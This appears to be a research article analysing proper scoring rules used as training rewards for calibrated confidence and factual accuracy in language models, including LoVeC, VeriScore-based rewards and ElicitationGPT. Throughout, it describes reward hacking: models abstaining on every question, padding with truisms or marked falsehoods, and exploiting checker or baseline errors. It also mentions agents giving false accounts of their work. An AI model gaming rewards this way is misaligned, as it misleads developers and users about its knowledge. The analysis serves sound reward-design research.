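| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |

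The last two columns show the two hackable rewards. On modified HotpotQA, they fell furthest short of the right-or-wrong reward on the questions with the least information, as expected if a model gives up when its chances are poor. Some models ended up writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, they gave up on nearly every question.

The theory predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. Doubling the Brier loss makes giving up optimal when the probability of being right is below 0.5. The threshold for the log version is 0.65, and that version was at least as damaging on every row. But on the hard BigMath questions the model was right only about a third of the time, well below both thresholds, and doubling the Brier loss barely affected it. A model has to try giving up before training can reinforce it, and whether that happens early enough may be a matter of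 luck. This might also explain why the larger model in the earlier HotpotQA experiment never collapsed, although the two experiments also used different training and grading methods.

Developers can stop the log score from rewarding a model for giving up by setting a minimum confidence. Tan and colleagues kept confidences between 1/202 and 201/202 and multiplied the log term by about 0.19, which makes an honest attempt better than giving up throughout that range. Accuracy returned to 62.7% on modified HotpotQA with both relevant paragraphs, and to 53.3% on easy DeepMath questions.

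A non-hackable reward can still train a model badly. Accuracy on easy DeepMath questions was 33.1% under the Brier-log hybrid and 53.1% under the right-or-wrong reward, with similar losses on medium and hard questions. Part of the cause may be that the hybrid gives little incentive to attempt difficult problems. When the probability p of a correct answer is small, the expected reward for reporting confidence honestly is about p²/2, half that under RLCR.

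The choice among non-hackable rewards also affects whether an imperfectly trained model errs towards overconfidence or underconfidence. If the true chance is 0.7, stating either 0.5 or 0.9 instead lowers the expected reward by 0.04 under RLCR. Under the hybrid, stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05 and stating 0.9 lowers it by 0.13, so a model unsure of its own chances does better to understate its confidence. Tan and colleagues compared eight rewards, ordered from those that penalize overconfidence least to those that penalize underconfidence least. The trained models mostly followed the same order, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted responses distorted the results.

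### Paying a model to abstain

A developer may prefer a model that declines to answer when it is unsure. Tan and colleagues describe a scheme by Kalai and colleagues that sets a threshold t and pays 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected reward for answering is

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and only a model with more than a 75% chance of being right should risk it.

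This rule is proper but not strictly proper for the model's credence, because it elicits only whether the credence is above or below t. Damani and colleagues tested an equivalent reward with a threshold of 0.5, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they told the trained model never to abstain and asked for its confidence, accuracy was 62.1% and the calibration error was 0.31. The poor calibration is unsurprising because the training had never scored a numerical confidence.

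Combining many thresholds produces a reward for the number itself. Suppose a model states confidence c, and the developer treats it as answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above. If threshold t has weight w(t), the rewards are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt.

Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c², which is the RLCR reward. An RLCR score is therefore the average score the model would get in a quiz whose penalty for errors is drawn at random, with mild penalties more likely than harsh ones. Giving every threshold equal weight produces the Brier-log hybrid. Tan and colleagues prove that every weakly non-hackable reward has this form for some weighting of the thresholds, apart from one constant added for right answers and another for wrong answers, where the constant for right answers must be at least as large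 as the one for wrong answers.

They also suggest building abstention into a confidence reward by subtracting f(τ) from f and g(τ) from g, where τ is the chosen threshold. Applied to RLCR, this makes the honest expected reward (p − τ)², which rises with p above τ as intended. However, if abstaining counts as a wrong answer at 0% confidence, it earns τ², and an honest attempt earns less than that until p reaches 2τ. With τ = 0.3, the model would do best to decline every question it had less than a 60% chance of answering correctly. A simpler option is to leave RLCR unchanged and give a fixed reward r for an explicit "I don't know". The model then answers when p² is above r, so r = 0.09 sets the threshold at 30%.

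### The single event the score covers

The number q is the probability that the grader accepts the final answer. In these experiments the grader was sometimes an exact string match, sometimes a measure of word overlap and sometimes another language model. If a model is certain of a fact but expects a 20% chance that the grader will reject its wording, the best confidence to state is 80%.

The explanation around the answer doesn't affect the reward. A response that proves its answer and one that supports the same answer with an invented citation earn the same reward if they state the same confidence. The analysis of uncertainty matters only if it leads to a better confidence estimate, and it may not need to be specific to do that. Damani and colleagues report that their mathematics model's analyses were generic and often unrelated to particular steps of the solution, although its calibration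 error was only 0.10.

To get more specific analyses, the researchers first trained a version of the mathematics model on 500 examples written with the help of a stronger model. On questions outside mathematics, this version often reached the correct answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Its accuracy on these questions was 43.8%, and a one-line warning in the prompt raised it to 49.8%. Low confidence in such a response would be an honest forecast about the number in the answer field, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a judgment of the reasoning. Similarly, an agent can accurately forecast whether its work will pass a test and still give a false account of how it did the work.

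A longer text may have no final answer for q to describe. If a report makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 36%. Stating that number would be honest, but readers need a confidence for each claim to know which ones to doubt.

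## Splitting a text into claims and scoring each one

Someone has to decide what the claims in a text are before a developer can attach a confidence to each one. The sentence "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics in 1903 and in chemistry in 1911" can count as one claim, as two, or as five if the number of prizes, the two fields and the two years are counted separately. Each claim is then a yes/no event, so any proper scoring rule for a single probability applies to it.

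The usual pipeline has five steps:

1. A language model extracts the claims and rewrites each one to make sense alone, so that "she won it again in 1911" names the person and the prize.
2. The model that wrote the text gives each claim a probability.
3. A checker, usually another language model with search results to hand, decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Its verdict is the outcome label.
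4. A scoring rule turns each probability and label into a number.
5. The developer adds or averages these numbers to get one reward for the whole text.

Properness covers only the fourth step.

### A confidence for every sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, skip the extraction step by treating each sentence as one claim. Their method, LoVeC (short for long-form verbalized confidence), trains a model to write a whole number from 0 to 10 after each sentence to show how sure it is that the sentence is correct. A checker rates the sentence on the same scale, using the middle of the scale for sentences that are partly right. Dividing both numbers by 10 gives a confidence c and a rating f. The reward is proportional to the average over all sentences of

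1 + [f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)]/R,

where R is a constant that sets the scale.

If the rating is 0 or 1, the bracket is the log score. For ratings in between, the best confidence to state is the model's expected rating for the sentence. That is 5 both for a sentence certain to get a 5 and for one equally likely to get a 0 or a 10. The stated confidence combines how much of a sentence is wrong with how likely it is to be wrong, and a reader can't separate the two.

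Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on WildHallu, a set of questions on topics that people had asked chatbots about. They trained one version using reinforcement learning with the reward above and another using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair had the same sentences, but the preferred one had the checker's ratings and the other had random ratings that differed from the checker's. In theory, training on these pairs favours the most likely rating over the average one, so a sentence with a 60% chance of a 10 and a 40% chance of a 0 should get a 10 instead of a 6.

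| Method | WildHallu: Brier loss | WildHallu: calibration error | WildHallu: rank correlation | Biographies: Brier loss | Biographies: calibration error | Biographies: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.209 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.089 | 0.151 | 0.59 | 0.166 | 0.261 | 0.59 |
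| LoVeC, reinforcement learning | 0.060 | 0.082 | 0.63 | 0.101 | 0.111 | 0.69 |
| LoVeC, DPO | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.62 | 0.092 | 0.061 | 0.67 |

The rank correlation measures whether sentences with higher confidence also have higher ratings. On WildHallu, the untrained model had a lower calibration error than the reinforcement-learning version, but its confidences were almost unrelated to which sentences were right. Both trained versions did well on all three measures, including on biographies, which were not in the training data. DPO performed about as well as reinforcement learning despite its theoretical flaw, perhaps because the ratings were rarely as sharply divided as in the example.

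Zhang and colleagues also tried quadratic and linear rewards. When the models rated a fixed text, the calibration error was 0.025 with the log reward, 0.087 with the quadratic one and 0.108 with the linear one. They attribute the log reward's success to its being proper, but the quadratic reward is proper too. More likely, the log reward did better because it penalizes confident errors more steeply.

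The published code adds several steps to the formula. It rescales the log score so that a perfect forecast earns 10, raises the result to the power 1.5 to exaggerate differences, adds 0.15 for each point of the checker's rating, and gives −30 if the confidence is missing or invalid. The power makes the reward slightly improper. If a sentence is either wholly right or wholly wrong, a model with a credence of 0.7 would maximize its expected reward by stating about 0.72, although rounding to whole numbers mostly hides this.

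A larger flaw is that the bonus for correct sentences is too small to make the model prefer them. With this code, a true sentence tagged 10 earns 33.1 and an obvious falsehood tagged 0 earns 31.6. A sentence with an 80% chance of being right, honestly tagged 8, earns 29.5 on average. A sentence must have a chance above about 95% of being right to earn more than a deliberate falsehood. The model's average reward by the end of training was 29.8, so it would have earned more by writing only obvious falsehoods and tagging them all 0.

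The model didn't do this. Its average rating was 0.72 before training and 0.73 after, and its answers stayed about the same length. Like the larger model that never collapsed under the log reward on HotpotQA, it may not have explored this behavior during training.

A bad text can score well even if the model doesn't deliberately include falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues intend this, since they want the model to mark its hallucinations, not necessarily to avoid them. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* lists LoVeC among the methods that treat accuracy as secondary. In one of the LoVeC paper's examples, the model writes that doctors commonly treat stiff person syndrome, an autoimmune disorder, with antibiotics for an underlying bacterial infection. The model gives this sentence a confidence score of 2, which is good calibration, but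 the text would be better without the sentence.

### Which claims to include

A model that writes freely also chooses which events to forecast, and a proper scoring rule doesn't determine which claims are worth making. Suppose a model could make three independent claims, with credences of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, and each claim is scored as 1 minus its Brier loss. If the model reports its credences honestly, the claims score 0.9525, 0.84 and 0.76 on average, for a mean of 0.851. Dropping the 0.6 claim raises the mean to 0.896.

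The table compares several rewards for different selections from these claims. The last two columns ignore the stated confidences.

| Claims in the text | Mean of 1 − Brier loss | Sum of 1 − Brier loss | Minus the total Brier loss | Expected share of claims that are true | Chance that no claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.851 | 2.55 | −0.45 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 and 0.8 | 0.896 | 1.79 | −0.21 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
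| 0.95 only | 0.953 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| None | undefined | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1 |
| All three and a truism | 0.888 | 3.55 | −0.45 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| All three and a known falsehood, marked 0% | 0.888 | 3.55 | −0.45 | 0.59 | 0 |

An averaged score favours making only claims that are nearly certain. A score that only subtracts points makes silence the best choice. A summed score rewards every extra claim, especially claims whose truth or falsity is obvious. "Water is wet" at 100% and "Paris is in Peru" at 0% both earn a full point, which is more than the model can expect from an uncertain claim. Under all three methods, the model still gets the best expected score on any claim it makes by reporting its honest confidence.

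### Rewards that only count supported claims

Most rewards for factual accuracy leave out the confidences and use the share of claims that a checker supports. VeriScore, a common tool for this, extracts the verifiable claims from a text and checks each one against web search results. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used it as a reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the model's answers got shorter, as expected from the table. When they also rewarded detail, the answers went off topic. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one model wrote that he was an immigration attorney, offered to say more about immigration law, and then listed many correct facts about it.

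Their final reward for a text with T claims, F of them supported, is

F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

The 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero, but it also favours longer texts. For the three claims above, the first term averages 0.475 with the surest claim alone, 0.583 with two and 0.588 with all three, so adding the 60% claim raises it only slightly. The second term rewards detail, with each extra fact adding less than the last, and the third is meant to prevent irrelevant padding. Chen and colleagues report that, across six benchmarks, precision (the share of claims that are supported) rose by 23.1 points and the number of supported facts by 23%.

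*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes a stricter reward, called binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. If the checker catches every falsehood, the last column of the table gives the expected reward, and an empty answer is best. The penalty for moving away from the original model is then the main thing that keeps the model from giving empty answers.

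These rewards give no credit for expressing doubt about a claim. A model can only include the claim or leave it out, which matches how people usually write. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps this choice for the final answer but adds confidences to the reasoning before it. VeriScore checks each step of the model's reasoning, and a step counts as reliable if the share of its claims that are supported reaches a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrites the original answer to use only the reliable steps. The model learns from these examples to label its own reasoning and write an answer from the parts it labels reliable.

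| Model | Training | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 60.2% | 79.4% | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | VeriScore-based reward | 60.3% | 78.0% | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Binary reward | 62.7% | 76.2% | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Calibration-aware generation | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.9% | 67.7% | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | VeriScore-based reward | 63.0% | 80.6% | 68.0 |
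| Llama-3.1-8B | Binary reward | 62.6% | 81.0% | 68.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Calibration-aware generation | 70.4% | 79.0% | 71.8 |

Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by a target number, capped at 100%. On Llama, both factuality rewards added supported claims and left precision almost unchanged. Calibration-aware generation raised precision on both models by seven to eleven points. Answers from the Qwen3-8B version were 63% shorter, yet recall fell by only six points. Some of the missing text was presumably false, and some may have been true claims beyond the target number, which don't increase recall.

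Luo and colleagues justify the threshold with the same rule as for abstaining, where a threshold of t means that a false claim does t/(1 − t) times as much harm as a true one does good. They chose the thresholds that gave the best VeriScore results, around 0.4 to 0.5. At 0.4, the rule implies that a falsehood does only two thirds as much harm as a truth does good. A doctor who thought a falsehood did 19 times as much harm would need a threshold of 0.95. The threshold also applies to the share of a step's claims that are supported, not to the probability that the step is true. At 0.4, a step can count as reliable with 60% of its claims unsupported, and GPT-5 is then instructed to treat it as fully correct.

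The final VeriScore evaluation also used GPT-5, so it may favour answers modelled on GPT-5's own rewriting. Independent evidence on this kind of training is discouraging. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five earlier methods, including the reward from Chen and colleagues. They trained the same Llama model with each method and compared the results on the same four tests. Apart from two results on long answers, no method improved significantly on the untrained model.

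With the reward from Chen and colleagues, 36% of the biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant to the question. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. In a separate attempt to repeat the original experiment, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of supported facts fell. This suggests that the published gains are not easy to obtain, but it doesn't refute them, because that run used a tenth of the original training steps.

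### Paying for improvement over a baseline

A different way to discourage padding is to pay for a claim only if it improves on what the reader would have assumed anyway. Let b be the baseline, the probability given to the claim before anyone reads the text. The reward is the Brier loss of the baseline minus the Brier loss of the report r:

(b − y)² − (r − y)².

If the model's credence is p, the first term averages (b − p)² + p(1 − p) and the second averages (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The uncertainty of the event cancels, and the expected reward is

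(p − b)² − (r − p)².

Changing r doesn't affect the first part, so stating r = p is still strictly best, and an honest claim scores (p − b)². Honesty isn't always best under the skill scores that Gneiting and Raftery warned about, because they divide by the reference forecast's score instead of subtracting it.

| Claim | Baseline b | Credence p | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truism | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0001 |
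| An obvious falsehood, marked 0% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| A weak hunch on an open question | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| A common myth, marked 2% | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| A specific date that few readers know | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.79 |

Truisms and obvious falsehoods now earn almost nothing, and silence earns exactly nothing. Correcting a myth pays well, as it should.

RLCR, the reward of correctness minus Brier loss, is the special case where b is 0. The baseline's loss is then 0 for a false claim and 1 for a true one, which equals the correctness bonus. That choice suits a single answer, because a wrong one earns nothing. But if a developer added up RLCR rewards over a long text, every truism would earn a full point.

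The rewards have to be added rather than averaged, or the model will again drop all but its best claim. But with added rewards, a model could state the same surprising date five times in different words and earn 0.79 each time. Updating the baseline as the text goes on prevents this. After the model has said that the date is 90% likely to be right, the baseline for a paraphrase is 0.9, so repeating the claim earns nothing.

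Updating the baseline also stops the model from earning more by revealing its belief in stages. Suppose the baseline for a claim is 0.1 and the model believes the probability is 0.9. Reporting 0.9 at once earns 0.64 on average. Reporting 0.5 first earns 0.48, and raising the report to 0.9 later earns another 0.16, so the total is still 0.64.

An honest claim never has a negative expected reward, so the reward still favors mentioning everything on which the model differs even slightly from the baseline. To account for the reader's time, a developer can subtract a small penalty k for each claim. The model should then include a claim only if its credence differs from the baseline by more than √k, which is 0.2 for a penalty of 0.04.

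### Who sets the baseline

The reporter shouldn't set its own baseline, the probability readers gave a claim beforehand. If it did, a model certain of a truism could set the baseline to 0 and score a full point. A baseline of 0.5 for every claim is no better, because a truism and an obvious falsehood would each score 0.25, more than a claim with an honest credence of 0.8.

A frozen copy of the model from before training is easy to set up and hard to manipulate, but it shares most of the model's knowledge. If the model already knew an obscure date, b and p are nearly equal, and the model earns almost nothing for telling the reader. Training on this reward would then teach the model to report only what it has just looked up or worked out. A weaker model might better represent an ordinary reader, although a patient and a doctor need different baselines.

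Whoever sets the baseline must see the claim first, because nobody knows in advance what a free text will assert. But seeing the claim can change the baseline. Before anyone suggests a date, the chance that a given person was born on 4 March 1931 is perhaps one in tens of thousands. A model asked "Was this person born on 4 March 1931?" may answer 0.5, since people seldom ask about such a precise date without a reason. If the writer's credence is 0.9, the claim earns 0.81 with the first baseline and 0.16 with the second.

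A writer trained on this reward can also exploit mistakes in the baseline. If the baseline model wrongly gives 0.5 to one truism in a hundred, the writer can learn to look for those truisms and repeat them. Even rare errors matter, because the writer chooses which claims to make.

### Forecasting the checker

All these calculations treat the outcome label as the truth, but the label is really a checker's verdict. Suppose the checker accepts 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones. A claim with a credence of 0.9 then has an acceptance probability of

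0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

A strictly proper rule makes 0.75 the best report. As with a single answer, the model is forecasting the checker's verdict, so it should report 0.3 even for a claim it assigns zero probability of being true, if the checker has a 0.3 chance of accepting that claim.

A reader who knew the two error rates could recover the credence by subtracting 0.3 from the report and dividing by 0.5. A developer can also correct the labels before scoring. If an accepted claim counts as y = 1.4 and a rejected one as y = −0.6, the label averages 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. When the Brier loss is written as r² − 2ry + y, it is linear in y, so its expected value is the same as with perfect labels and the best report is again 0.9. The corrected labels are noisier, which slows training.

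Both corrections assume that the error rates are known and the same for every claim. In practice, a checker probably finds evidence more easily for famous people than for obscure ones. Suppose it accepts 95% of true claims about famous people, 50% of true claims about obscure people and 10% of false claims about either. The best report for a credence of 0.9 is then 0.87 for a claim about a famous person and 0.46 for a claim about an obscure one. A reader would wrongly conclude that the model had a lower credence in the claims about obscure people.

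An unreliable checker also weakens the incentive to be informative. If the baseline also forecasts the same checker's verdict, it changes from b to 0.3 + 0.5b, and the report changes from p to 0.3 + 0.5p. The expected reward for an honest claim then falls from (p − b)² to (p − b)²/4.

Zhang and colleagues compared their final checker, GPT-4o with retrieved evidence, to two human raters on 312 sentences. The checker's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average human rating, close to the 0.91 between the two raters. The checker therefore ordered the sentences much as the raters did, but it could still be generally too strict or too lenient, which rank correlation doesn't measure.

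They also varied the checker used in training. With GPT-4o as the judge in both cases, the calibration error on a fixed text was 0.050 when GPT-4o supplied the ratings for DPO and 0.098 when a copy of Llama-3-8B supplied them. This is what one would expect if models learn to predict their own checker's ratings. But the reinforcement-learning version also trained on a Llama copy's ratings, and its error was only 0.025. Amatya and colleagues found that switching the judge or the source of evidence changed their results more than any of the training methods did.

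### What a list of claims leaves out

Extraction introduces its own errors. If a text contains the sentence about Marie Curie and one false claim, its precision is 50% when the extractor counts the sentence as one claim and 83% when it splits the sentence into five. A model trained on precision can therefore raise its score by writing true sentences that split into many claims, without becoming more accurate.

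Extractors also leave out some claims. VeriScore drops unverifiable claims, and an older tool called SAFE drops those it classifies as irrelevant. According to Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore's creators objected that SAFE's filter also removed many verifiable claims. The checks described so far give little evidence of how often extraction goes wrong. The comparison with human ratings used whole sentences. Luo and colleagues found that 96% of their rewritten answers were fully supported by the original reasoning and answer, but this tests the rewriting rather than the extraction. To measure extraction errors, people would have to compare texts with the claims extracted from them.

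Extractors can easily mishandle hedges. If a text says that a treaty "may have been signed in 1648", an extractor that drops the hedge turns this into a flat assertion, and the writer loses points if the date is wrong. If the extractor keeps the hedge, the claim is almost impossible to refute. Extractors can also drop context. "Many people believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, but it isn't" contains a false clause that the writer explicitly rejects, and an extractor might treat it as the writer's own claim.

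Separate confidences also don't show how claims depend on each other. Suppose a model writes ten facts about a John Smith and is 80% sure it has the right John Smith. If it has no other doubts, the ten facts are either all true or all false. Another model writes ten unrelated facts and is 80% sure of each. Both models report the same ten confidences and have the same expected score, but the first text has a 20% chance of containing an error and the second has an 89% chance.

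Eliciting the whole pattern would require a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of true and false. It takes less work to ask for a few conditional claims, such as a 98% chance that Smith was born in 1931 if this is the right Smith. The developer scores such a claim only when the condition holds, so the honest conditional probability is the best report.

Scoring each sentence alone also misses contradictions between sentences. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the model describes a 1993 US Supreme Court decision on scientific testimony. It states with a confidence of 8 that the ruling moved the job of evaluating expert evidence to a panel of scientific advisers. Three sentences later, it states with a confidence of 10 that the ruling stressed the trial judge's role as gatekeeper for such evidence. The two claims are hard to reconcile, but no term in the reward compares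 them.

A plain sum or average of the claim scores ignores how much each claim matters. A wrong dose in a medical leaflet lowers the score as much as a wrong street name in the manufacturer's address. A developer can give important claims more weight, and the rule stays proper as long as the weights don't depend on the stated confidence or the outcome. But someone still has to choose weights for claims that nobody has seen yet.

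The most serious problem with scoring claims separately is that a text can mislead even when every claim in it is true. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a drug relieves headaches and 90% sure that it doubles the risk of stroke. If the score is the average of 1 minus the Brier loss, the headache claim alone has an expected score of 0.953 and the two claims together have 0.931, so the model scores higher by leaving out the warning. Adding up each claim's improvement over a baseline, such as the probability readers already gave it, reverses this. If readers gave the headache claim a probability of 0.5 and the stroke claim 0.02, the expected improvements are 0.20 and 0.77, so leaving out the warning loses most of the reward. But the serial number of the machine that pressed the tablets would score just as well if it surprised readers equally, unless someone had decided beforehand what readers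 need to know.

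## Reading a text as answers to a fixed list of questions

Before reading any reviews, a teacher can decide which questions a review of a homework solution should answer. For a proof by induction, the teacher might ask whether the hypothesis, the base case and the induction step are each correct. A review can then be read as answers to those questions, however the student words it, and a scoring rule can compare them with the teacher's. The student no longer chooses which claims the rule scores, so padding a review with truisms does not raise its score.

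Wu and Hartline developed *ElicitationGPT* for peer grading, in which students review each other's homework and an instructor reviews some of the same submissions. The instructor's reviews supply both the questions and the right answers.

### From a review to a score

The method uses a language model as a language oracle, a component with two narrow tasks. It summarizes a set of texts as a list of points, and it decides whether a given text agrees with a point, disagrees with it or is silent about it. It never judges how good a review is. Scoring a student's review takes six steps:

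1. The developer collects the instructor's reviews of several submissions for the same assignment.
2. The oracle summarizes them as a list of points, such as "the base case is correct".
3. The oracle marks each instructor review as agreeing, disagreeing or silent on each point. These marks are the outcome labels.
4. The developer takes the share of instructor reviews that agree with a point as its baseline.
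5. The oracle marks the student's review in the same way, without seeing what the instructor wrote about that submission.
6. A proper scoring rule compares the student's answers with the instructor's. If the student is silent on a point, the rule treats the baseline as their answer.

*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts for a later version that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. For every evaluative statement in an instructor's review, the model writes its opposite, so that "part B is correct" and "part B is wrong" become a single point. It then groups these pairs by topic and redrafts the groups four times to reach ten to twelve points.

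The last step relies on the earlier "know-it-or-not" assumption that a student either knows the answer or knows nothing beyond the baseline, so the student's credence on each point is 1, 0 or the baseline. Lu and colleagues note that text can also express degrees of belief, and that a reader might take "the base case is likely correct" to mean 70%. They adopted the assumption because the reviews in their data either took a side or gave no information.

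A student doesn't need to know the baseline to use this scheme. Silence, or writing "I don't know", gives the right report automatically.

### The V-shaped rule

Wu and Hartline scored each point with what they call a V-shaped rule. Let p be the baseline, and let θ be 1 if the instructor agrees with the point and 0 if the instructor disagrees. For a baseline of one half or less, the scores are

- agree: 1/2 + (θ − p)/(2(1 − p))
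- disagree: 1/2 − (θ − p)/(2(1 − p))
- silence: 1/2.

The same formulas apply to the opposite statement when the baseline is higher. The table gives the scores for a point that the instructor agrees with in 20% of submissions.

| Student's answer | Score if the instructor agrees | Score if the instructor disagrees | Expected score at credence 0.2 | Expected score at credence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
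| Agree | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| Silence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disagree | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |

Compared with silence, a right "agree" gains 0.5 and a wrong one loses 0.125. This four-to-one ratio matches the odds against the point, so a student who hasn't read the homework breaks even by guessing. A student who has read it and knows the answer always does better than 0.5. Plotting the best expected score against the student's credence gives two straight lines that meet at the baseline, which is how the rule got its name.

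The formula in the June 2024 version of *ElicitationGPT* appears to swap the scores for the two kinds of wrong answer. In this example, a wrong "agree" would earn 0 and a wrong "disagree" would earn 0.375. A student who hadn't read the homework would then expect 0.575 from "disagree" and 0.5 from silence, so the rule would not be proper. The linear form in Lu and colleagues avoids this problem.

Li and colleagues derived the V-shaped rule in 2022 as the best way to motivate effort when an agent can either do the work or skip it. In the example, a student who reads the homework and settles the question expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7, while a student who skips it expects 0.5. This gap of 0.2 is the largest that any proper rule with scores between 0 and 1 gives at this baseline. The gap under one minus the Brier loss is 0.16. At a baseline of 0.5, the gap is 0.5 under the V-shaped rule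 and 0.25 under one minus the Brier loss.

Wu and Hartline combined the points in two ways. One averages the scores. The other scores the student only on the point where their report has the highest expected score. Both keep the rule proper, but under the second, a student who is certain about one point may have no reason to look at the others.

### What happens when the oracle makes mistakes

If the oracle reads every text correctly, the procedure is proper under the know-it-or-not assumption, because it only applies a proper rule to the student's actual answers. This holds even if the oracle summarizes the instructor's reviews badly. If the list includes a question about handwriting but none about the proof, the score is less useful, but the student still does best by answering the handwriting question honestly.

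Misreading the student's review is more serious. Lu and colleagues state a theorem, which they credit to Wu and Hartline, that the procedure remains proper if the oracle gets each answer wrong less than half the time. They assume the oracle reads the instructor's reviews perfectly, since instructors usually state their opinions clearly.

The V-shaped rule shows why the limit is one half. Suppose the oracle mistakes "agree" for "disagree", or the reverse, with probability e. A student who is certain that the point is true expects a score of 1 − e from "agree", 0.5 from silence and e from "disagree". Agreeing is best as long as e is below one half.

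The theorem is stated for any proper rule for these three answers, but it doesn't seem to hold for all of them. Suppose the score is one minus the Brier loss, the baseline is 0.2, and a student is certain that the point is false. "Disagree" earns 1 if the oracle reads it correctly and 0 if the oracle inverts it, so with a 10% error rate it earns 0.9 on average. Silence earns 0.96 if the oracle always recognizes it, so the student would do better to stay silent. The V-shaped rule avoids this because its scores for "agree" and "disagree" always add up to 1. Inversions pull the expected score towards 0.5, but it falls below 0.5 only if they happen more than half the time.

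Another theorem holds however well or badly the oracle reads students' reviews. If a student has no information about the submission, no review they write has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The oracle turns any text into one of three answers without seeing the instructor's review, and at the baseline none of the three scores higher on average than "I don't know". Flattery, length and hidden instructions to the model therefore can't help such a student, because they can only change which of the three answers the oracle records.

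Asking a model to grade the review directly offers no such protection. Wu and Hartline found that fabricated comments can raise a student's expected score when a language model compares the review with the instructor's. Suppose a judge gives one point for every match with the instructor and nothing for silence or a mismatch. A student who writes "disagree" on a point with a baseline of 0.2 will match the instructor 80% of the time without opening the homework. (Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, also found model judges easy to manipulate, even though their scores matched human ratings best.)

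Under the V-shaped rule, a student who knows nothing gets the same expected score from all three answers, so fabrication neither helps nor hurts on average. A developer who wants silence to be strictly better could raise the score for silence from 0.5 to 0.55. The rule would still be proper in the example, since the right answers score 1 and 0.625, but the reward for doing the reading would shrink from 0.2 to 0.15.

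### Students who are only partly sure

Lu and colleagues don't calculate what happens when the know-it-or-not assumption fails, but the last column of the table above shows the effect. A student with a credence of 0.3 thinks the point is probably false. Their expected score is 0.5625 for "agree" and 0.5 for silence, so they have an incentive to assert it anyway.

The reverse happens with common points. Suppose the instructor finds 80% of proofs correct, and a student thinks a particular proof is 70% likely to be correct. The student gets the highest expected score, 0.5625, by calling the proof wrong. A classmate who reads the review might then rewrite a proof that the student thought was probably fine.

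The V-shaped rule elicits only whether a credence is above or below the baseline, so "agree" means "more likely than usual". A reader who knew the baseline and the rule could interpret this correctly, but ordinary readers will take "agree" as a plain assertion.

Scoring answers by one minus the Brier loss would avoid these false assertions. If "agree" counts as a report of 1, "disagree" as 0 and silence as the baseline p, the student's best answer is the one whose number is closest to their credence. "Agree" is then best only when the credence is above (1 + p)/2, which is at least one half, and "disagree" only when it is below p/2, which is at most one half, so no student gains by asserting something they think is probably false.

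The Brier version has a different weakness. It can discourage a student from commenting on a point that the instructor might not mention. When the instructor doesn't mention a point, Lu and colleagues average the two possible scores, weighting them by the baseline. Under the V-shaped rule this average is 0.5 for every answer, so the student neither gains nor loses by commenting. Under the Brier version with a baseline of 0.2, the average is 0.2 for "agree" and 0.84 for silence, so the student loses 0.64 by commenting. If the instructor does agree with the point, "agree" scores 1 and silence scores 0.36, so the student gains 0.64. Even a student who is certain of the point should therefore mention it only if the instructor is more likely than not to mention it too.

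| At a baseline of 0.2 | V-shaped rule | One minus the Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Agree" is best when the credence is above | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "Disagree" is best when the credence is below | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Expected gain from settling the question | 0.20 | 0.16 |
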